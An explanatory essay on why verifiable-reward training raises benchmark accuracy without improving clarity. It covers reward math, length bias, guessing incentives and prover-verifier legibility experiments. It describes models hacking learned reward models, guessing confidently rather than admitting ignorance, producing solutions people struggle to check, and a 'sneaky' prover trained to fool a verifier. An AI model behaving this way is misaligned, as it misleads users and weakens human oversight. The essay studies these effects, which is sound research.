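# Why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can raise benchmark scores without making language models more useful

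## How verifiable-reward training works and how usefulness is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model earns a reward only when the program accepts its answer. Since late 2024, laboratories have used RLVR to raise scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming, often by a wide margin. However, a model can score higher on these tests without giving more useful answers, even to very simple questions.

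In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his online textbook, Lambert explains verifiable-reward training with the problem "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" Suppose a model gives two responses. One is just the number 77 in a box. The other lists the eight primes, notes that 1 is excluded because a prime has exactly two divisors, adds the numbers in order and ends with 77 in a box. A student could learn from the longer response and spot a mistake in it, while the shorter one gives her only the answer. The program that decides the reward, here called the checker, extracts the boxed number from each response, compares it with 77 and gives both responses the same reward.

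### Where RLVR sits in training

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training follows, and Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* places supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and RLVR in this stage.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts, and a person or another model has to write each response. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives as one reason for relying on reinforcement learning that a model trained to imitate human reasoning cannot easily surpass the human examples, while a model that receives only a score may find methods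 that nobody wrote down.

RLHF bases its score on human preferences indirectly, through a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the procedure. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on written examples, trained a reward model to predict which output their labellers would prefer, and then adjusted the language model to earn high scores from that reward model. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A language model can also choose the preferred responses in place of human labellers. For the helpfulness reward model behind DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, pick the better response in each of 66,000 pairs.

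### One training step

RLVR keeps this loop but replaces the reward model with a checker. Each step begins with a batch of prompts for which the developers have a reference answer or a test. The model writes several responses to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. In DeepSeek-AI's runs, each step used 32 questions with 16 responses per question, or 512 responses in total. The checker scores every response, and the algorithm then updates the model's parameters.

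Suppose ten of the sixteen responses to the primes question end in 77 and six are wrong, perhaps because they count 1 as a prime and reach 78. The ten correct responses receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0. The update makes the text of the correct responses more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek-AI used, bases this update on a comparison of the responses within the group. The cycle then repeats, and Lambert notes that training may go over the same questions hundreds or thousands of times.

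For mathematics, the checker usually compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the submitted function on known inputs and check the outputs. Lambert gives the example of a Python function for the Fibonacci numbers, tested at positions 0, 1 and 10. His sample solution, which computes each number by calling itself twice, passes all three tests. But it would need about 40 billion calls to compute the fiftieth number, and the tests cannot detect this slowness, which a user might well care about.

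Some developers add small terms to the reward. DeepSeek-AI rewarded its model for putting its reasoning between the required tags, and the first RLVR recipe penalized unfinished responses. Neither term depends on how readable the explanation is.

### The two objectives

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, set the two methods side by side in a common notation. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ the response, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. RLHF seeks the parameters that give the highest expected score from a preference reward model $r$:

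$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

RLVR puts an indicator in the place of $r$. The indicator equals 1 if the answer matches the reference $y^*$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\,\big]$$

Here $z$ is the reasoning the model writes before it responds. In practice, the checker matches only the answer it extracts from $y$, so the boxed number and the full explanation receive the same reward.

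The expected value of an indicator is a probability, so the RLVR objective is the model's probability of answering correctly, averaged over the training prompts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which for mathematics is usually accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. For example, DeepSeek-AI sampled 64 responses to each problem of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and reported the average proportion correct. The training objective and the benchmark score are thus the same quantity on different questions, so we would expect RLVR to raise such scores.

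The reward model $r$ can in principle respond to anything that influenced the people or models who made the comparisons. Lambert's contrasting prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, and scoring a response requires judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness as well as its accuracy. Doubts about whether $r$ captures those judgements faithfully did much to make RLVR attractive.

### The name, and why laboratories adopted the method

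The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024), a report on a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained on roughly 30,000 prompts covering school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. Their objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they found that average scores across their evaluations tended to drop as the drift grew. According to Lambert, the group first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" fits better because a programming task can have many solutions that pass the same tests, with no single true answer.

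The idea was older, as Lambert says; rewarding a system for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1 showed how much it could achieve at a larger scale. By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Part of RLVR's appeal is its low cost. Comparing a model's numerical answer with the correct one takes almost no computing, and the same answer always gets the same mark. According to Karpathy, RLVR offered "high capability/$" and so absorbed computing that laboratories had meant for pretraining. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning beforehand. The company reports that the run raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% and used computing worth about $202,000 at the rental rate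 it assumed.

A checker is also harder to exploit than a learned judge. A preference reward model only approximates human preferences, and a language model trained against it for long enough learns to exploit its errors, which researchers call reward hacking. When DeepSeek-AI trained against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming benchmark, fell. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the checker's reward, results got worse on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and averages elsewhere were noisier.

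These are good reasons to distrust a learned reward, but both groups measured the damage largely by benchmark scores. A reward model that reduced accuracy somewhat but made responses clearer would also look bad by that measure. Verifiable rewards have their own limit, since no checker exists for most of what people ask. In an earlier post that Willison excerpted, Karpathy asked, "how do you give an objective reward for summarizing an article?"

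Developers have since applied the method to much more than mathematics and code. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, a guide to training its Nemotron 3 Super model, lists 21 training environments, including chat, safety and instruction following, and warns that training on a single environment causes severe regressions on other benchmarks. A model described as trained with RLVR may therefore have been trained on more than mathematics, and findings from training on a narrow set of tasks may not apply to training on a broad one.

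### The reasoning trace and the final response

Models trained in this way generally write a reasoning trace, then a final response addressed to the user. The trace is the model's working, so it shouldn't be judged as finished writing. It is often long, and the product may hide it from the user or show only a summary. Lambert gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, which he asked for a short poem about a goldfish. The trace rambles in half-sentences about bowls, fins and sunbeams, with a note to avoid clichés, but the poem that follows is tidy and rhymed.

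The model writes the response with the trace in its context, so an error in the trace can end up in the response. But a response can be clear even when the trace is muddled, or curt or unhelpful even when the trace is lucid. In training, DeepSeek-AI graded helpfulness on the final summary alone and harmlessness on the whole output, including the trace.

Much of the research on legibility (how easily a reader can follow a solution and tell whether it is right) concerns reasoning traces. Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models and tested how much an incomplete trace helped a weaker model finish the task. Traces from the highest-performing models helped least. This finding is a concern for anyone who wants a weaker model to monitor a stronger one, but we can infer little from it about people who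 read only the final response, because the readers in the experiment were language models and they read traces.

### Four measures of usefulness

Benchmark accuracy is how often a model gets a certain kind of task right. It doesn't measure properties of a response that the scoring rule ignores, or performance on tasks that nobody has turned into questions with known answers. Usefulness is how well a response serves the person who asked. Four measures of it are in use, and their results can conflict.

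The most common measure of usefulness is side-by-side preference. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site ranks models by these votes. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model under a setting called style control, which is meant to separate the effect of length, formatting and tone from that of content. The votes reflect first impressions, since visitors often cannot tell which of two confident answers is correct and do not come back to report that the advice failed. Style control reduces the advantage of padded answers, but layout and length also help make an explanation easy to follow, so the adjustment may remove some of what a study of clarity is meant to measure.

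Many chat benchmarks replace the human rater with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work this way, and WildBench also gives its judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge's scores are predictions of human preference, and they are sometimes unreliable. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that trivial changes to the set-up, such as the order of the options, can shift results by as much as the gains researchers report.

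User satisfaction is measured among people using a model for their own tasks, through ratings, surveys, complaints and whether they return. These measures can reflect whole conversations and real needs, which a single vote does not. But most users never leave a rating, those who do may not be typical, and people can be pleased with an answer because they haven't noticed a mistake in it. Satisfaction also depends on speed, price and the product's design.

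Expert acceptance means that someone who knows the field judges finished work good enough to use, as when the maintainer of a software project merges a change rather than sending it back. Experts catch faults that beginners would miss and no test covers. Expert review is slow and expensive, so samples are small, and reviewers differ in their standards. An expert may also approve an explanation that the student who needed it cannot follow.

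The closest measure to what most people mean by usefulness is what the user achieves. For example, researchers could test whether a student who read the model's explanation of primes can find those below 30 on her own, or whether a programmer finished sooner and wrote code that still worked a month later. Such studies need a comparison group and time to follow users. The outcome also depends on the user's skill and effort as well as on the model, just as a tutor's unclear explanations and a pupil's lack of interest could lead to the same exam mark. Even when researchers find an average effect on outcomes, it doesn't show which property of the responses produced it.

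### Products with mixed training

Commercial models are trained with both RLVR and RLHF, which limits what a fault in a product can show about either method. Lambert writes that models with heavy RLVR training "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". DeepSeek-R1's final stage added the two kinds of reward together. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR, then RLHF to improve results on chat benchmarks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* guide adds a stage in which the model learns from several specialised teacher models. Closed laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning but doesn't give its share.

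Either RLVR or RLHF could make an assistant long-winded. RLVR tends to lengthen what a model writes, and Lambert recalls that early RLHF systems grew wordier because human raters slightly favoured longer responses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* recipe includes a length penalty in its RLHF stage to reduce verbosity, which shows that the developers expected the problem but not where it came from.

Training models to imitate other models' outputs makes the effects of RLVR even harder to isolate. Tu and colleagues counted how many factual questions various models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, left 1,136 unanswered. A model of the same size that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs left 102, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. The fine-tuned model therefore left far fewer questions unanswered than the chat model without going through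 RLVR itself. RLVR could still be responsible, because DeepSeek-R1 had gone through it.

Comparing one model immediately before and after its RLVR stage avoids much of this, and Lambert and colleagues released the versions of Tülu 3 that make it possible. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which had already gone through preference tuning, RLVR raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6%. The score on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares chat responses, rose from 33.5 to 34.5, so chat quality did not suffer as far as that judge can measure it. The average on safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. But the run took 65 hours on eight processors, with a penalty keeping the model near its starting point, so it is weak evidence about the far longer runs that followed.

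## What a correctness-only reward cannot distinguish

A correctness-only reward depends on nothing but whether the checker accepts the answer, so the bare 77 and the worked solution to the primes problem earn the same amount. GRPO then gives them the same weight in the update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, defines an advantage for each response, a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability:

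$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right five times. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625\times 0.375}$, about 0.484. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, about +0.77, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.625)/0.484, about −1.29.

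The only inputs to this calculation are five ones and three zeros. A correct answer with a clear explanation gets an advantage of +0.77, and so does a correct answer with garbled reasoning or two errors that cancel out. GRPO also assigns the response's advantage to every token in it, so a sentence that helps the reader gets the same credit as one that confuses her.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show what this adds up to for one prompt. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the correct responses more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ the same average for the wrong ones. The update is exactly

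$$g=\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Only differences between the correct responses and the wrong ones affect the model. Differences among the correct responses average out.

If all eight responses are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, even if one of its explanations is far better than the other seven. Using recorded solve rates for the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculated that about 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups and reports that all-correct ones became more common during training. Questions that a model always gets right would be a natural place to work on explanation, but a correctness-only reward provides no signal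 there.

### When an unrewarded quality drifts, falls or rises

How training affects a quality that the checker ignores depends on how that quality correlates with correctness. Suppose a group of sixteen responses has ten correct and six wrong. The proportions are the same as before, so the advantages are again +0.77 for each correct response and −1.29 for each wrong one. If some of the responses explain each step, the sum of their advantages indicates whether training favors explaining.

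| Explained responses among the 10 correct | Explained responses among the 6 wrong | Sum of their advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −1.29 |
| 5 | 2 | +1.29 |

When half of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones explain their steps, explanation is unrelated to correctness and the update does not push it either way. How often the model explains its steps can still drift. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that a model which always gives the same correct solution and a model which spreads its probability over many correct solutions are equally good under the RLVR objective. Chance differences in sampling tend to compound, because a kind of solution that turns up more often in one sample receives more of the update and so turns up more often in the next. Lochab and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy setting with three correct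 outputs, where they could observe every probability. Even when the outputs started out equally likely, GRPO ended up concentrating on whichever correct one had been overrepresented by luck. Once a solution's probability is far below 1/N, where N is the number of responses per prompt, it rarely appears in a sample and so is unlikely to recover.

This drift is random, so it could lead to the clear style. But developers often start RLVR from a model they have already tuned to write well, and random changes to that model's style are more likely to make its writing worse than better.

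In the second row of the table, the quality competes with correctness. For example, a model might have a limited number of tokens, so that defining terms for a beginner leaves fewer for checking the arithmetic. Responses that define their terms are then more common among the wrong answers, and training makes them rarer. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when training works as designed, because the model becomes more accurate by explaining less. Researchers have measured a loss of legibility in models trained for correctness alone.

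In the third row, the quality helps the model answer correctly, so it rises with correctness. A model that writes out intermediate steps or keeps track of units probably makes fewer mistakes, and its work is easier to follow. This is the best reason to think that RLVR could improve explanations without anybody rewarding them, though how much it improves them is less certain. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training and concludes that RLVR reinforces an intermediate step only to the extent that the step raises the chance of passing the checker. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found in experiments that reasoning became reliably easier to check only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

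The helpful steps may also be in the reasoning trace, where the user doesn't see them. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes how training on final answers leads models to try branches and revise them in the trace, while the solution that follows tends to be orderly. A long, messy trace could therefore raise accuracy without changing how clear the final response is.

### What holds a model near its starting point

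Training can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. If nearly all of a model's correct answers are clear when training starts, the samples contain few muddled correct answers to reinforce.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the Tülu 3 team used, changes the objective to

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first departs from the second, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

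$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Because $R$ is either 0 or 1, this rule multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that this leaves the proportions among correct responses unchanged. If 90% of the starting model's correct answers to a question were usable, 90% of the trained model's would be too. The trained model would answer correctly more often, so it would give more usable answers, and under these ideal conditions RLVR would benefit users.

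Many training recipes leave out the KL penalty, which limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that in RLHF the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A rule-based checker doesn't lose accuracy when the text changes in this way, so developers can drop the penalty and save memory and computation. This reasoning holds for correctness, but the penalty also helped preserve other qualities of the model's writing, and nothing replaces it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that the variety of a model's outputs keeps declining without the penalty, and that keeping the penalty lowers training accuracy somewhat.

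Even with a penalty, a real model cannot adjust the probability of each response separately, since all of its responses depend on the same parameters. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the consequence with a model with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model gives a valid output 93% of the time and nearly preserves the starting model's proportions among the valid outputs. Another gives a valid output 98% of the time but produces the same output 88% of the time. Once the penalty is weak enough, the second candidate scores higher on the objective, because five points of validity outweigh the lost variety. The usual form of the penalty also does little to stop a model from losing responses it used to produce. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that the share of questions solved at least once in many attempts fell significantly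 with or without this penalty.

If training followed the ideal rule and multiplied the probability of every correct response by the same factor of at least one, a trained model could not do worse than its starting model when both make many attempts. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that the trained model solved 28% in one attempt, against 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, the trained model solved only 30%, while the starting model solved 40%. Training must therefore have made correct answers to some of the puzzles much rarer. In October 2026, *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) was still examining how such imbalances arise when the penalised objective gives no incentive for them.

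This evidence concerns the variety of correct solutions, which is easier to count than their clarity. It shows that the proportions of different correct solutions change in practice, but not that worse explanations become more common. The remedy Lochab and colleagues propose, spreading probability evenly over the correct solutions, would give a muddled solution as much weight as a clear one.

### Length

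GRPO in its original form divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens in the response. With the advantages from the eight-response example, each token of a correct answer gets a weight of +0.0077 if the answer is 100 tokens long and +0.00077 if it is 1,000 tokens long. For wrong answers, the weights are −0.0129 and −0.00129. Liu and colleagues observe that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, since long wrong answers are penalised less per token. They argue that the growth in response length during training, which many people had read as a sign of deeper reasoning, may be partly due to this division. When they removed both it and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer.

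Papers disagree about how much the effect matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees on the direction of the effect but judges its size not very significant in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. The effect is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm in which correct responses come to dominate the update and responses get shorter. The same analysis predicts shorter responses where the model is mostly right and longer ones where it is mostly wrong. According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so each token counts equally regardless of response length.

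None of these choices depends on how much the reader wants to know. A model usually answers elementary questions correctly, so training would push it towards shorter answers to them, even though people who ask elementary questions often need longer explanations.

### When a higher score leaves fewer useful answers

Training could raise a model's accuracy while reducing the share of its answers that are useful, as these invented figures illustrate. An answer counts as useful here if it is correct and clear enough for the person who asked to use it. Before training, the model answers 60% of questions correctly and 90% of those correct answers are clear enough to use, so 54% of all its answers are useful (0.60 × 0.90). After training, it answers 75% correctly but only 70% of those are clear enough to use, so 52.5% are useful (0.75 × 0.70).

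To break even, the usable share after training would have to be 0.54/0.75, or 72%. In general, if accuracy rises from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and the usable share was $u_0$, the break-even share is

$$u_1=u_0\,\frac{a_0}{a_1}$$

A large gain in accuracy can thus offset a large loss of clarity. In the invented case, users are worse off only if clarity falls by more than 18 points, and if it fell only to 80%, the share of useful answers would rise to 60%. When accuracy is already high, a much smaller loss of clarity cancels the gain. If accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, users break even when clarity falls to about 88%, a loss of about two points.

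The result also depends on the example's assumption that a correct but unusable answer is worthless. Suppose such an answer is worth a tenth as much as a usable one, perhaps because the user can copy the number. Training then raises the total value slightly, from 54.6 to 54.75. A programmer who only needs code that runs may value an unexplained answer almost as much as an explained one, while a student may get nothing from it.

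### Guessing and "I don't know"

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else also gives the model no reason to admit ignorance. If its best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

Suppose a model answers "I don't know" in seven of eight attempts and makes a wild guess in the other. If the guess is right, it has an advantage of about +2.65 and each abstention has one of about −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are zero and so are all eight advantages, so the honest answers gain nothing over the confident error. Guessing therefore never leaves the model worse off than abstaining.

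Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $c$, while a correct one still earns 1 and abstaining still earns 0. The expected reward for guessing is $p-c(1-p)$, and this is positive only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of $c = 1$ for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Setting $c$ to zero gives the ordinary reward, which has a threshold of zero. A user asking about a drug dose needs a higher threshold than one asking for help with a crossword, but a correctness-only reward applies no penalty for a wrong answer in either case.

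Developers can change this incentive, and Tu and colleagues note that some rewards include a component for well-judged refusals. But a penalty helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Tu and colleagues counted fewer unanswered questions, which fits the prediction, but they consider such side effects "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR".

### Why a benchmark with the same checker misses the loss

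Benchmark accuracy measures the same thing as the training objective, so a model can come to favor one accepted response over another without changing its score. If a benchmark gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", the score also stays the same when a model stops admitting that it doesn't know and starts giving confident wrong answers.

Even with the usual safeguards, a benchmark measures only accuracy. New questions guard against a model that has memorised the old ones, and more questions make the estimate of accuracy more precise.

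Checking only the final answer can also hide an improvement. Tu and colleagues describe a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning is valid and the answer is correct, and they report that it often shows larger gains from RLVR than answer accuracy alone. Valid reasoning isn't necessarily easy for a beginner to follow, but this result is evidence against assuming that whatever a checker doesn't measure must be getting worse.

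### Sutskever's argument about the choice of training tasks

The trouble could also lie in which questions developers choose to train on, as well as in how a checker scores the answers. In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that models seemed cleverer than their effect on the economy implied. Sutskever, who worked at Google and OpenAI and is now at SSI, agreed that this was confusing. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When told about the second, it apologises again and brings back the first.

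Sutskever offered two possible explanations. The one he called more whimsical is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other concerns how developers choose tasks for reinforcement learning. In pretraining they use all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build, and Sutskever thinks they "take inspiration from the evals" because they want the new model to look good on release. If models also generalise poorly from the tasks they practise, their benchmark scores will improve more than their performance on other tasks.

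Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Both he and Patel thought the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that current models resemble the first. Patel drew two possible remedies from the comparison: training models on a much wider range of tasks, or finding a way for learning one task to improve performance on others.

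Sutskever's worry would apply even if checkers could grade clarity perfectly, since a model could learn to explain competition problems clearly and still handle a user's messy spreadsheet badly. The worry would shrink if laboratories trained only on questions that users really ask, but a correctness-only reward would still give clear and muddled answers the same score if both were correct. His own example is a failure of correctness, which good enough tests could catch.

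Published research gives Sutskever's two premises some support. Liu and colleagues trained a model on questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks, one of them drawn from MATH itself. This is normal practice and they disclosed it, but it shows how close training tasks can be to the tests. The evidence on generalisation is mixed. The *DeepSeekMath* team used reinforcement learning with a learned reward model on questions from two mathematics datasets, and scores rose on every benchmark they tried, including ones in Chinese, though all the benchmarks were mathematical. Tu and colleagues cite work across several domains in which performance on logic, simulation and table tasks improved when the training included those subjects. That result fits Sutskever's view better, as does NVIDIA's warning that training on a single environment harms performance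 elsewhere.

None of this establishes that commercial laboratories choose training tasks to suit the benchmarks, or that such choices explain the weak economic effect Sutskever was trying to account for. He hedged the claim himself, with "from what I hear" and "it could explain a lot". He is well informed but has a stake in the matter, since he was also arguing that the field needs new research ideas more than further scaling. Slow adoption by firms could produce the same gap between scores and economic impact even if the training had no faults. A proper test, which Sutskever did not present, would compare a model's gains on public benchmarks with its gains on fresh tasks taken from users, with full knowledge of what the model had trained on.

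## Training experiments on readable and supported explanations

Training a model for correct answers could make its explanations worse, better or no different. The most direct test is to compare its explanations before and after such training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. It was the first clear demonstration that a model's solutions can become harder to check while its accuracy rises.

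### Accurate solutions that people struggled to check

The researchers started with a model from the GPT-4 family, lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text that included human-written proofs and derivations. They trained it by reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, using a checker that compared each final answer with the known one. They added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT to an existing collection. The objective included a small KL penalty, which might have helped preserve the starting model's style.

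The model became very accurate, but its solutions first grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways within one response. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct. At about 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length. Solving a problem twice may well help a model avoid mistakes, which would explain why the reward encouraged it, but readers who wanted one clear method had to work through several.

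To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. Each contractor saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, and judged the whole solution rather than just the final answer. The contractors got no feedback on their performance and worked for no more than four hours each, which limited the effects of practice and tiredness. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements, including those on the remedy described below.

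The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. The loss was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, which are where a user most needs to catch a mistake.

Because the contractors had a time limit and longer solutions take longer to read, some of their errors may have come from running out of time rather than from muddled writing. A patient student with no time limit might have done better. The study also left out problems that yielded only correct or only incorrect solutions, so it shows little about questions that a model always gets right. Finally, the contractors only had to spot errors, not learn a method from the solution and use it on another problem.

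The model also had no separate reasoning trace, so its solution was both its working and the text for the reader. The researchers list this as a limitation. In a current reasoning model, the same training pressure might make the trace harder to read but leave the final response readable.

### Training against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tested a remedy based on the idea that a solution is easy to follow if a much weaker reader can check it. They used a small language model, the verifier, as that reader and a larger one, the prover, to write the solutions. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover.

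Two properties make a prover's solutions checkable in their sense. Completeness means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect solutions, even from a prover that is trying to fool it. No real model achieves either perfectly, so the researchers aimed to get close by repeating three steps:

1. They collected correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers and trained the verifier to give the correct ones higher scores.
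2. They trained the prover to play two roles under different prompts. In the helpful role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role it earned reward for solutions that were incorrect and convinced the verifier.
3. They added solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data, returned both models to their original weights, and began the next round.

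The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions, which contain the kinds of error that fooled the last one. As the verifier gets better at catching errors, the prover has to do more than make its solutions look good if it is to score well in its helpful role.

The reward that worked best puts being convincing ahead of being correct. Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the solutions sampled with it. The prover's reward is

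$$R=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } v>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -v & \text{if } v>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } v\le 0\end{cases}$$

In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.6 above average gets a reward of 0.6, and an incorrect one with the same score gets −0.6. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1, which is worse than the incorrect but convincing one. A reward based only on correctness would have given the correct solution full marks. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool, and they did not test the results on people.

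Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became more localised. An early solution to a problem about a lemonade stall rambled about the meaning of "lemonade". A later solution about the cost of paint was orderly but miscalculated 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875.

As training went on, the contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they could check them as well as the starting model's solutions. The prover also solved many more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy called the legibility tax.

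These results come from the main study, but the finding that people got worse at spotting sneaky errors over the rounds comes from an earlier pilot, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The pilot had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy.

The method also depends on a suitable verifier. Training behaved similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, but became unstable with one a tenth the size of the smallest of these. In one sample from the unstable run, the prover answered a question about a father's age with many sentences about defining useful concepts and notations, which sounded like a careful explanation but explained nothing, and then gave the answer in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover wrote accurate solutions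 that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better tuning would have helped in both cases. Even so, a small language model is not automatically a good substitute for a human beginner.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might overstate the tax, because the same text had to both reach the answer and explain it. They suggested that one model could reason in any form while another turned the result into a readable justification. Kim and Lee (2026) built a system of this kind in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They put the original tax at about 20 percentage points, with accuracy of 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

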